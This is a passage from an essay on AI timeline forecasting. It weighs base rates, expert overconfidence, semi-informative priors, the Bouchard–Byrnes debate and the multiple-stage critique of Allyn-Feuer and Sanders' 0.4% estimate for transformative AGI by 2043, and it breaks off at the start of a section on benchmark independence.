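Opposing claims of near certainty also show overconfidence, even when the right answer is unknown. In a survey of about 1,400 LessWrong readers that Slate Star Codex cites, about 80 were at least 99.9% sure that our galaxy contains other intelligent life, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that it doesn't. Whichever group is right, at least 80 of those 250 people are wrong. Their error rate is therefore at least 32%, while their stated confidence implied at most 0.1%.

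### From trivia and politics to technology

These error rates don't transfer directly to a forecast about a paradigm. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, general-knowledge questions seem to produce relatively high overconfidence, while weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who all get regular feedback on their judgements, show little or none. Someone who forecasts the fate of AI paradigms may see only two or three results in a career, so they have less opportunity than a weather forecaster to learn when 1% is the right probability.

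Longer forecasts add to the difficulty. Tetlock and Gardner say that experts beat chance most easily when they looked one year ahead, and that their accuracy was approaching chance at three to five years. Forecasts over longer periods are rarely tested because researchers have to wait so long for the results. *Long range subjective probability* draws on questions about national borders and nuclear weapons that Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be settled until 2022. The paper also says that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

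Tetlock's 15% is the share of events that happened after experts gave them "little or no chance", whether the reasoning behind the forecast was good or bad. In the formula for argument error, it therefore corresponds to the final probability, not to the chance that a sceptic's argument is flawed. If all we knew about LLMs was that a typical political expert gave them "little or no chance" of reaching AGI, 15% would be a sensible estimate. A forecaster who has checked a good argument can go lower. The experiments don't measure how much lower, but they do show that a feeling of certainty is not enough to justify going from 15% to 0.1%.

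### Inventions that experts ruled out

Slate Star Codex argues that claims of technological impossibility have an especially poor record. It gives three famous examples, though the history behind each is more complicated than the anecdote.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. After reading a newspaper report of the speech, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more atoms. He didn't know of any element that would sustain one, so the popular story that he worked out how to produce atomic power less than a day after the speech is overstated. Other scientists discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later. Rutherford had been talking about firing particles at atoms one at a time, which he called a poor and inefficient way to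 get energy. He was right about that method but mistakenly extended his verdict to all others.

In May 1782, the astronomer Joseph de Lalande wrote to a newspaper, the *Journal de Paris*, mainly to argue that a machine with beating wings that Jean-Pierre Blanchard was building could not fly. It never did. But Lalande also ruled out rising by means of vessels lighter than air, and the Montgolfier brothers gave the first public demonstration of their hot-air balloon in June 1783. Some accounts wrongly say that he told the French Academy a hot-air balloon was impossible.

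Wilbur Wright, by contrast, misjudged when people would fly but never said that flight was impossible. In a speech in Paris in 1908, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. He made the remark after a disappointing season of glider tests, and we have it only from memory (another version has him say a thousand years). The error is still striking because hardly anyone alive knew more about the problem.

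Rutherford and Lalande both had good reasons to reject one method, but then also rejected others they had examined less carefully. This pattern is more favourable to LLM sceptics than the anecdotes suggest, because "Text-only models working alone won't reach AGI" is like Lalande's claim about beating wings and may well be true. The risk is that sceptics will be just as confident that no system containing an LLM will reach AGI.

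### Why the anecdotes mislead

Articles about predictions rarely mention the times an expert correctly said that something couldn't work. In 1775, for example, the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and no one has built a working one since.

Past cases in which distinguished experts wrongly called an invention impossible prove that such mistakes happen, but they don't show whether experts are wrong in one case in five or one in five hundred. Writers remember the mistakes, because they are funny, and forget most of the correct denials. Suppose experts have called 1,000 inventions impossible and 20 of them later worked. If writers remember 15 of the 20 mistakes and only two of the 980 correct denials, a reader who counts the anecdotes will conclude that 15 out of 17 denials are wrong, or 88%, when the real rate is 2%.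 These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Slate Star Codex also quotes Arthur C. Clarke's "first law", that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". The law rests on the same kind of sample, and it gives the wrong answer for physicists who call perpetual motion impossible.

Optimistic predictions are also recalled selectively, because companies advertise the ones that came true and critics remember the embarrassing ones. A fair record has to start with a list of forecasts written down before the outcomes were known.

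### The record in AI

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that their judgement about when AI will arrive is unreliable. Because they chose the cases for their fame, the paper can't be used to estimate an error rate, but it shows what went wrong in each.

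The most relevant case for LLM sceptics is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that AI researchers had mistaken some early successes for progress towards human intelligence. He wrote that people cope with ambiguity and pick out what matters without following explicit rules, so programs built on such rules would stall. Most researchers dismissed him, but he was largely right about that paradigm.

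Dreyfus's opponents remember that he remarked on how badly computers played chess and then, in 1967, lost to a program called Mac Hack. Computers went on to master chess and later to recognise images and hold conversations, mostly through methods he had not criticised. Dreyfus was therefore a good guide to whether rule-based AI would reach human level, but a bad guide to whether computers would ever do the things he listed.

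In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI specialists put the probability at about 8.6%. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in tournaments such as the one Moore and colleagues studied, put it at about 2.3%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores.

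The result favours the specialists over the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of almost four, which suggests that skill at forecasting politics doesn't fully carry over to AI. But a single result can't show that the specialists were badly calibrated. The superforecasters would have done much worse if they had rounded their 2.3% down to "no chance". In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

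Forecasters who follow AI closely have made the same mistake within a year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete already looked too conservative. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided within months that this was wrong too, and then found the case more ambiguous.

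### Optimists who were wrong

Forecasters have also overestimated AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do, and more than sixty years later they still can't. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

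Hinton's forecast was partly right, since neural networks did become very good at reading certain kinds of scan. But he seems to have underestimated the rest of a radiologist's job, and how much harder it is to replace a professional than to pass a test. An optimist who infers from benchmark scores that AI can do 90% of knowledge work risks making the same mistake.

More recent optimists have missed by less. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described superhuman AI arriving within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a later review by the AI Futures Project, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario depicted. Progress was surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems, on which the scenario had predicted AI would score 85% by mid-2025. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's rapid take-off would move to between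 late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters graded their own work, but they published all their quantitative predictions for others to check.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* likewise describes a benchmark on which forecasters as a group expected too much. It also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. This link is useful because nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but a long-term view that comes with short-term predictions can gain or lose credibility every year. The link is imperfect, because a sceptic may expect LLMs to do very well on every benchmark and still fail to reach AGI, and rising scores would not count against that view.

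On the whole, specialists have predicted that individual AI results would come later than they did in some years, and earlier than they did in others. Every prediction of full human-level AI whose date has passed was too early. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because if AGI doesn't exist yet, all of those predictions must have failed, and predictions that it would take a century have not yet come due.

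### Five failed paradigms

The best base rate for the sceptic comes from counting paradigms. A reasonable list of those that serious people expected to lead to human-level AI might be:

- general problem-solving with hand-written symbolic rules, the basis of Simon's forecasts
- the perceptron, an early neural network that the US Navy in 1958 expected would one day walk, talk and be conscious of itself
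- expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules and inspired a large Japanese state programme in the 1980s
- Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand
- deep reinforcement learning in games and simulated worlds, which some DeepMind researchers argued in 2021 could be enough for general intelligence

None of the five earlier AI paradigms has produced AGI. How confident should that make us that the sixth, the LLM, won't either?

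Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If a kind of trial has succeeded s times in n attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the probability of success next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before the first trial, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After five attempts with no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/7 chance of success, or about 14%. This is a respectable argument against optimists, since someone who starts from 1/7 needs other evidence with a total likelihood ratio of nearly 600 to reach 99%. But a 14% chance is far too high to support near-certainty that the paradigm will fail.

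The sceptic can fairly object to the starting point. With no trials at all, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, and nobody should think that a new AI paradigm has an even chance of reaching AGI. A more general version lets the forecaster choose a starting chance of 1/N. After n failures and no successes, the chance for the next attempt is

1 / (N + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table shows the effect of other starting points and of splitting the history more finely so that it contains 20 failed paradigms.

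| Starting chance for a new paradigm | After 5 failures | After 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95% | 0.83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.098% |

This method gives a 0.1% chance that a paradigm will reach AGI only if the forecaster started with an estimate of about 0.1%. Past failures greatly lower a starting estimate of 1 in 2 but have little effect on one of 1 in 1,000. So a sceptic who cites the failed paradigms in support of 0.1% is relying on a belief about how hard AGI is that doesn't come from those failures.

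Statisticians have a shortcut that doesn't need a starting chance. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from asking how large the probability p could be before a run of n failures became a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The earlier figure of about 3,000 forecasts for a rate of 0.1% came from the rule of three, and the same number applies to paradigms. The rule is a poor approximation for five trials, but the exact equation gives a 95% upper limit of 45%. Five failures are therefore compatible with any success rate from zero to nearly half.

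For comparison, Slate Star Codex considers the chance that somebody will disprove Pythagoras's theorem next year. It assumes that mathematicians have checked 5,000 great theorems about as thoroughly, and that these have stood for an average of 200 years without being disproved. That makes a million years of trials, so by the rule of three the chance that a given theorem will be disproved is below about three in a million a year. The record of AI paradigms is about 600 times too short to support an upper limit of even 0.1%.

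### Are the five cases really five trials?

The count of failed paradigms is open to dispute. The perceptron looked finished by 1970, yet the networks inside today's LLMs descend from it. If neural networks are a single paradigm, the perceptron was an early stage of it rather than a failure, and we don't yet know whether that paradigm will reach AGI. Reinforcement learning has also returned, as part of how LLM-based systems are trained. A sceptic who listed neural networks as a failed paradigm in 1975 would have been wrong to expect nothing more from them.

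The paradigms also weren't equal trials, because far more people, money and computing power have gone into LLMs than into Cyc or the perceptron. If AGI needs a certain amount of computing power whatever the method, the early paradigms had no chance, and their failure is weak evidence about a paradigm with a million times as much. If AGI instead needs an idea that nobody has had, extra computing power won't help and the old failures are more relevant.

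A long run of failures can also come just before a success. Samuel Langley's government-funded powered aircraft crashed into the Potomac on 8 December 1903, and the Wrights flew nine days later. On 16 December, a sceptic could have accurately listed every powered aeroplane ever built as a failure. That list would have been good evidence that flight was hard, but poor evidence about whether the Wrights' machine would work, because the earlier failures would have happened either way.

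### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson developed this kind of reasoning much further in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Because it is hard to say what counts as a paradigm, he mostly counted years spent trying to build AGI. He imagined someone who knows when researchers began to aim seriously at AGI, how much effort they have made since, and that they have not succeeded, but who ignores how good current systems are. That person's probability of AGI is a "semi-informative prior", a starting point to revise using other evidence.

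In the simplest version, each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave AI its name, is one trial. The forecaster chooses a chance of 1/N for the first year and lowers it after every failure by the formula above. After n failures, the chance of failing again next year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance for the year after is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

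m / (N + n − 1 + m).

Choosing N is the hard part. Davidson considered several reference classes, including technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, inventions that transformed the economy, and famous mathematical conjectures. These gave different values. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. As of 2020, the central figure gave about a 4% chance that AGI would arrive by 2036. Allowing for other ways to define a trial raised his overall estimate to about 8%.

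The table applies the simple version to the period from 2027 to 2040, after 70 years of failure. The middle column shows what the same starting chance would have implied to someone in 1956.

| Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2026, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 19% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 1.3% |
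| 1 in 7,000 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

These probabilities cover AGI by any route, so the figure for LLM-based systems must be lower. If LLM-based systems accounted for half of the total, their share of Davidson's range would be about 0.6% to 4%. This method can therefore support a near-zero forecast, and sceptics will not find a better source for a base rate. But it is only a starting point, because it leaves out most of the evidence, including everything LLMs have shown they can do and every argument about what they can't do.

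Counting calendar years also treats 1960, when a few dozen people worked on AI, as equal to 2026. Davidson tried counting researchers' labour and computing power instead, and his estimates went up because both have grown so fast. Suppose one trial is a fixed amount of research, equal to a seventieth of all the work done so far. If researchers do twice as much by 2040 as they have done since 1956, there are 140 trials to come, compared with 14 if each year is a trial. With a starting chance of 1 in 300 per trial, the probability of AGI by 2040 rises from 3.7% to 27.5%. A forecaster would have to justify 1 in 300 separately for the new kind of trial, but the estimate can depend heavily on how a trial is defined, which the historical record doesn't settle.

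A sceptic who gives LLM-based systems a 0.1% chance of reaching AGI by 2040, and considers that half of the total chance, has to assume the bottom row of the table. In 1956, that sceptic would have had to give the new field a 1% chance of succeeding in its first 70 years. Someone could defend that view by arguing that intelligence is extraordinarily hard to reproduce, but not by pointing to the 70 years of failure since, which lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 7,070.

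## Combining the routes to AGI into one probability

"This paradigm will fail" and "AGI won't come soon" are different claims. Someone who is sure that LLMs will never lead to AGI may still think another paradigm could get there soon, while someone else may expect LLM-based systems to succeed, but not before 2050. To get from the first claim to the second, a forecaster has to combine the probabilities of all the routes by which AGI could arrive.

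### Adding up the routes

If each route is defined by the core of the first AGI, no outcome counts twice, and

P(AGI by the deadline) = P(first AGI comes by then through route 1) + P(first AGI comes by then through route 2) + ...

The simplest version has two routes, LLM-based systems and everything else. Take a hypothetical forecaster with a deadline at the end of 2033. This forecaster gives a 10% chance that LLM-based systems suffice, meaning that developers could get them to AGI given enough time. If they do suffice, the chance that they get there by the deadline is 50%. If they don't, the chance that another paradigm gets there by the deadline is 2%. Then

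P(AGI by the end of 2033) = 10% × 50% + 90% × 2% = 5% + 1.8% = 6.8%.

(Another paradigm could also arrive in time if LLM-based systems would suffice but take too long. At the same 2%, that adds only 0.1 percentage points.)

A perfect proof that LLM-based systems can't reach AGI would lower this forecast to 2%, which is still twenty times Bouchard's 0.1% limit for AGI by 2032. The forecast is a sum of probabilities, none of which can be negative, so it can be below 0.1% only if every route is below 0.1%. The table shows the forecast with different inputs.

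| LLM-based systems suffice | They arrive in time if they suffice | Another paradigm arrives in time if they don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 0% | | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The forecaster needs very strong cases against both LLM-based systems and everything else to reach the last row. The arguments about text, errors and missing abilities mostly concern the first column and do little to justify the third.

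The same sum constrains optimists. Suppose an optimist accepts the 2% for other paradigms and is certain that LLM-based systems will reach AGI by 2033 if they are sufficient for it. To be 99% sure of AGI by then, the optimist must also be about 99% sure that LLM-based systems are sufficient.

### Bouchard and Byrnes on the second route

In October 2025, Bouchard's forecast led to a long online argument with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Neither expects LLMs to scale to AGI, so they argued almost entirely about the other route, a better paradigm. Bouchard had written that one would come eventually, and that nobody could tell how long it would take to discover. Even if someone discovered it soon, Bouchard thought it "extremely unlikely" that the paradigm would go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

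Byrnes replied with a thought experiment set in 2018. Leading experts can't yet build an AI that passes a school science test, but someone predicts that within seven years, a paradigm known from a paper or two will attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers, and produce systems that pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes thought Bouchard would have called this prediction extremely unlikely too, but it came true. He added that the next paradigm would start with much more computing power and better software than LLMs did.

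Bouchard wasn't persuaded. If LLMs are a path to AGI, they haven't reached it in seven years, and people who expect AGI soon think they need another two to seven, for a total of 9 to 14. If LLMs aren't a path, we can't infer from their progress how long a real one would take.

Byrnes objected that this answer at most showed that a new paradigm isn't almost certain to reach AGI within seven years. Bouchard had made the much stronger claim that it was extremely unlikely to, and Byrnes said Bouchard had given no reason to put the chance even below 10%. Byrnes would start near 50%, since some developments in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

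Bouchard agreed that this complaint was reasonable and said the judgement came from an intuition about how fast AI progresses, then offered some longer intervals. It took 41 years to get from backpropagation (1970), the standard way to train neural networks, to AlexNet (2011, though in fact 2012), the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. It took 73 years to get from the first theory of artificial neurons (1943) to AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol (2016). LeCun, who published his plan for human-level AI in 2022, said two years later that carrying it out would take "at least a decade and probably much more".

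Byrnes answered that these intervals start at the wrong point. Many research programmes have spent years or decades producing papers that few people read, and one of them may already have the right idea. He agreed that a paradigm needs far more than seven years from its first obscure paper, but he disputed that it needs that long from its last, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. He called a figure below 0.1% "way way too confident", even assuming that LLMs won't scale to AGI. He said he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had written "below 20%".

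Bouchard pointed out that the 0.1% was for AGI by any route within seven years, and that the post included no estimate for the step from a new paradigm's conception to AGI. Connecting the two requires an estimate of the chance that somebody has already conceived the right paradigm or soon will, and Bouchard considered that chance basically unknowable.

### What the comparisons support

Byrnes's comparison is a single case, and he chose the most successful paradigm so far. It shows that a paradigm can go from obscurity to dominating the field in seven years, but not that seven years are enough to reach AGI. It is therefore weak evidence for a 50% chance but much stronger evidence against a chance as low as one in a thousand, because progress on that scale is evidently more common than that.

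Bouchard's intervals don't end in AGI either, and they depend heavily on the starting point. LLMs took about 80 years if you count from 1943, or five if you count from the transformer in 2017. For much of the time Bouchard counts, computers were also far slower and few people worked on neural networks. The intervals do show that a good idea can take decades to succeed. But if 41 years is typical, an idea from 1991 would be expected to succeed in 2032, so slow development rules out AGI by then only if the right idea is recent or doesn't exist yet.

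LeCun's estimate is better support for Bouchard, because LeCun has a specific plan and a strong incentive to be optimistic. But his estimate implies 2034 at the earliest, only two years after the deadline, and a gap that small is weak evidence for odds of 999 to 1 against.

Bouchard is right that the post gave no number for the step from conception to AGI, but the overall forecast puts a limit on it. The chance of the second route is

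P(someone conceives the paradigm early enough) × P(it reaches AGI in time | someone does).

If the first factor is 30%, the second must be below about 0.33% to keep the product under 0.1%. If the first is 1%, the second can be nearly 10%. A forecaster who thinks the first factor is unknowable can't assume that it is 1%, so needs a very low number for the second. Byrnes was therefore right to question that number, although he attributed to Bouchard a figure that Bouchard hadn't given.

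They also disagreed about computing power. Bouchard cited a common estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly as many as each of the world's top three supercomputers. A large laboratory could afford that, but most researchers with an untested idea could not. Byrnes thinks the brain needs much less computation than today's LLMs, though he calls this opinion controversial. A participant in another online discussion estimated that the computation a human brain does in a lifetime would cost only about $200,000, and gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade even if current progress stalls. Bouchard's figure implies at least a thousand times as much computation per lifetime. Nobody knows which estimate is right, and a forecaster who allows some chance that the lower one is right will find it hard to keep the probability of the second route below 0.1%.

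### How soon the next paradigm might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long one would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. He dates the transformer to nine years ago and modern deep learning to sixteen, so his median forecast is nine more years for an advance as big as the transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning.

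If a years have passed since the last such advance, the law gives the next one a chance of

t / (a + t)

of arriving within t years. This reaches 25% when t is a third of a, which is three years for the smaller advance and just over five for the larger, in line with Alexander's figures. (Davidson's formula for AGI reduces to this when N is 1, the most optimistic value it allows.) For the seven years to the end of 2033, it gives 44% for an advance as big as the transformer and 30% for one as big as deep learning.

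Alexander then argues that a new paradigm would mature quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. This argument is directly relevant to the step that Bouchard left without a number. Alexander also thinks that new paradigms have mostly allowed scaling to continue after an old one stopped benefiting from it. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects that laboratories would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and progress would then resume where it had stopped. So he would forecast AI by extrapolating the progress of LLMs, even if LLMs themselves don't reach AGI.

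The readers' best objection was that Lindy's law uses only the time since the last advance, so its predictions change enormously with the date they are made. Alexander's own list has no advances between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 2007, the law would have predicted another 40 years without a breakthrough and given only a 7% chance of one within three years, yet deep learning arrived in 2010. A year after that, it would have predicted the next breakthrough within a year. Another reader noted that the list leaves out the 1980s work on backpropagation, and adding it would change the 2007 prediction a great deal.

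Defenders of the law answered that it is meant for people who know nothing else, and that its errors in both directions tend to balance. That is a fair defence, but AI forecasters do know other things. The number of researchers has grown enormously, which favours an earlier date, and advances may get harder to find, which favours a later one. Alexander considers both and expects the growth in researchers to matter more.

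Other readers doubted that the switch would be smooth. One complained that LLMs take nearly all the money, so a start-up with a different idea can't compete. Alexander replied that investors often fund strange ideas, and another reader pointed to four famous researchers who had each raised over $1 billion for what the reader described as non-LLM approaches. A third reader expected an economic crash if scaling stopped, with investment falling by orders of magnitude. Alexander agreed that several years without progress would be bad for the economy. This matters for the sum over routes because the 2% for other paradigms assumes that LLM-based systems fall short, and that failure could come with a crash that also cuts funding for their successors.

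Another reader asked why smaller laboratories, which can't afford to compete on scale, haven't already made one of the unusual proposals work. Their lack of success so far is limited evidence that no replacement is ready, since they may also be unable to afford the scale needed to show that a new idea works.

Even if Alexander's 44% is right, it is the chance of another big advance, and AGI might need two or three. The record of failed paradigms suggests a modest chance that any particular one suffices. With 10% for that, and a 50% chance that a paradigm which suffices also matures by the end of 2033,

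44% × 10% × 50% = 2.2%,

which is close to the 2% in the worked example. A forecaster can reasonably halve or double any of these numbers. But getting the result down to 0.05%, as the last row of the table requires, means dividing it by 44.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The strongest quantitative case for a very low total instead multiplies the probabilities of the steps that every route must pass through. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiply ten such probabilities and get 0.4%. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

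Their target, "transformative AGI", is far more demanding than AGI in the usual sense. It must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed it on a large scale by 2043. The last column of the table shows the product of the probabilities up to each step.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
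| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by urging caution | 90% | 0.67% |
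| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The third step lowers the combined probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least a hundred times the figure Bouchard cited. They also estimate that today's chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect this to improve by no more than about a hundredfold. AGI would therefore probably be cheap only if it needed much less computation than a brain. They are very unsure whether it would need less, and allow a range of four orders of magnitude either way.

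Multiplying the probabilities of several steps is correct only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 25%. But if the second always succeeds when the first does, the chance of both is 50%, and a forecaster who multiplies 50% by 50% gets an answer half as large as it should be. With ten related steps, the same mistake can make the answer hundreds of times too small.

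### The multiple-stage fallacy

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages an event must pass through, giving each a moderate probability, then multiplying them and trusting the tiny result. Anyone can make almost any event look improbable this way. One of his examples was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives about 2%, but Trump won the nomination the following year.

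People commit the fallacy mainly by failing to condition each stage's probability on success in the earlier stages, and by leaving out other ways to succeed. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so 50% is probably too low for the fourth.

Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of whether cryonics will work, and its author has replied that two cases are too few to establish a fallacy. Businesses often estimate in stages how many visitors to a website will buy something, and this works better than guessing the total. But a business can check each stage against thousands of past customers, and nobody can do that for transformative AGI.

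Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer this objection in their paper. They concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they deny having left out parallel paths, because their steps don't assume any particular algorithm. So the 60% for the first step already includes the sum over paradigms. They do assume that AGI will run on semiconductor chips, and they defend this at length. They also say that their probabilities are conditional. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, is much higher than it would be for a world not heading toward transformative AGI. They give higher risks of war and regulation for the same reason, since governments would react to the approach of AGI.

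One objection from the paper's critics is that some steps can compensate for each other. Suppose success depends on the sum of five independent quantities, each as likely to be above its average as below it. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that the sum is above average can be 1 in 2, because a large surplus in one makes up for a shortfall in another. Similarly, very efficient algorithms would lower running costs and also reduce the number of chips and power stations needed. The paper partly allows for this, since the 16% combines uncertainty about software with uncertainty about hardware. It is harder to tell whether the 46% fully reflects this compensation.

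A second criticism concerns the last five steps, which together give a 62% chance of derailment. One critic argued that if the first five steps have all happened by 2043, they will probably have happened just before then, leaving little time for a war to undo them. Sanders replied that the derailments would come earlier and prevent transformative AGI from arriving. But in that case they are among the reasons the first five steps might fail. If "production grows massively" means that production actually grows, then wars have not stopped it, and the answer is close to 1.1%, the product of the first five probabilities. The 0.4% is right only if those five probabilities are conditional on no derailments.

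Another criticism was that the paper counts only the ways events could hinder AI progress. A war might also speed it up, if governments invested heavily in AI. Sanders asked the critic who had raised this point for the odds that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and the critic answered "maybe 20%". At that figure, including this possibility would change the result only slightly.

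### How sensitive the product is

The ten probabilities have the same product as ten steps at about 58% each. The table shows that small changes to all ten make a large difference to the product.

| Probability of each of ten steps | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Few people can tell whether an unprecedented event has a 60% or a 75% chance, yet the choice changes the answer by a factor of nine. Errors in different steps are often correlated, as are errors in the arguments against LLMs, so a forecaster can't count on them to partly cancel.

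Say that a forecaster is torn between two views of the world, a difficult one in which each step has a 60% chance and an easy one in which each has 90%, and gives each view a probability of 50%. Averaging first and multiplying afterwards gives ten steps at 75%, or 5.6%. The correct calculation finds the product in each world and then averages:

½ × 0.6% + ½ × 35% ≈ 18%.

The correct answer is more than three times as high because success in the early steps is evidence that the world is the easy one, so the forecaster should raise the estimates for the later steps. Sanders has said that the product is small because he and Allyn-Feuer are uncertain about each step. That reasoning works for uncertainty about separate obstacles, but uncertainty that the steps share raises the product.

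The framework may also be wrong in some way that nobody has noticed. If there is a 10% chance of that, and transformative AGI would then have a 10% chance, the lowest of the judges' figures, the forecast becomes

90% × 0.4% + 10% × 10% ≈ 1.4%.

So the paper makes a good case for a probability of around 1% or a few per cent, but not for being sure it is below 1%.

Sceptics about LLMs can cite the 0.4% only if they also accept the paper's definition. If AGI only has to do office work at a computer, can be expensive, and need not exist in large numbers, the steps about running costs, robots, and chips and power no longer apply. The probabilities of the other seven steps multiply to about 9%. This figure is rough, because the later probabilities assume that the omitted steps succeeded. But it suggests that the paper's estimate is so low mostly because it requires AGI to be cheap, physical and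 widespread, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves call a much higher bar than AGI.

The same test applies to optimists. Someone who accepts the ten steps as necessary and is 99% sure of transformative AGI by 2043 has to give each step, including avoiding wars and regulation, a probability of about 99.9% on average. If each step gets 99%, the total is only about 90%.

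## Revising the probability as evidence arrives

A sum over routes reflects only what the forecaster knew when calculating it, and in 2026 important news about AI arrived every few weeks. Bayes's rule makes it easy to calculate a revised credence, but the forecaster has to supply the likelihood ratios and can easily choose ones that leave the credence unchanged.

A forecaster can best guard against hindsight bias by deciding in advance how to weigh possible evidence. The forecaster lists observations that would be surprising if the paradigm were a dead end, meaning only that it won't reach AGI by the deadline, and gives each one a date, a clear test and an estimated likelihood ratio. People who wait until after a surprising result to estimate the ratio tend to remember the result as less surprising than it was, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

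Suppose a forecaster gives an AI system a 50% chance of passing some test by December if LLM-based systems will reach AGI, and a 10% chance if they will not. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of LLM-based systems reaching AGI. If three independent results of this strength occur, the ratios multiply to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The last column of the table assumes instead that the three results overlap so completely that they count as one, so the ratio stays at 5.

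| Credence before | After three independent observations | If the three are worth only one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 36% |
| 1% | 56% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.5% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.0005% |

If a forecaster starts by giving a paradigm a one-in-a-million chance of reaching AGI, three surprises in its favor will still leave the estimate near zero, but they should make the forecaster suspect that the starting number was wrong.

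### Why benchmark results are seldom independent

Benchmark results are rarely independent in the sense this calculation requires, which is that learning one result wouldn't change the probability of another for someone who already knew whether the paradigm was a dead end.

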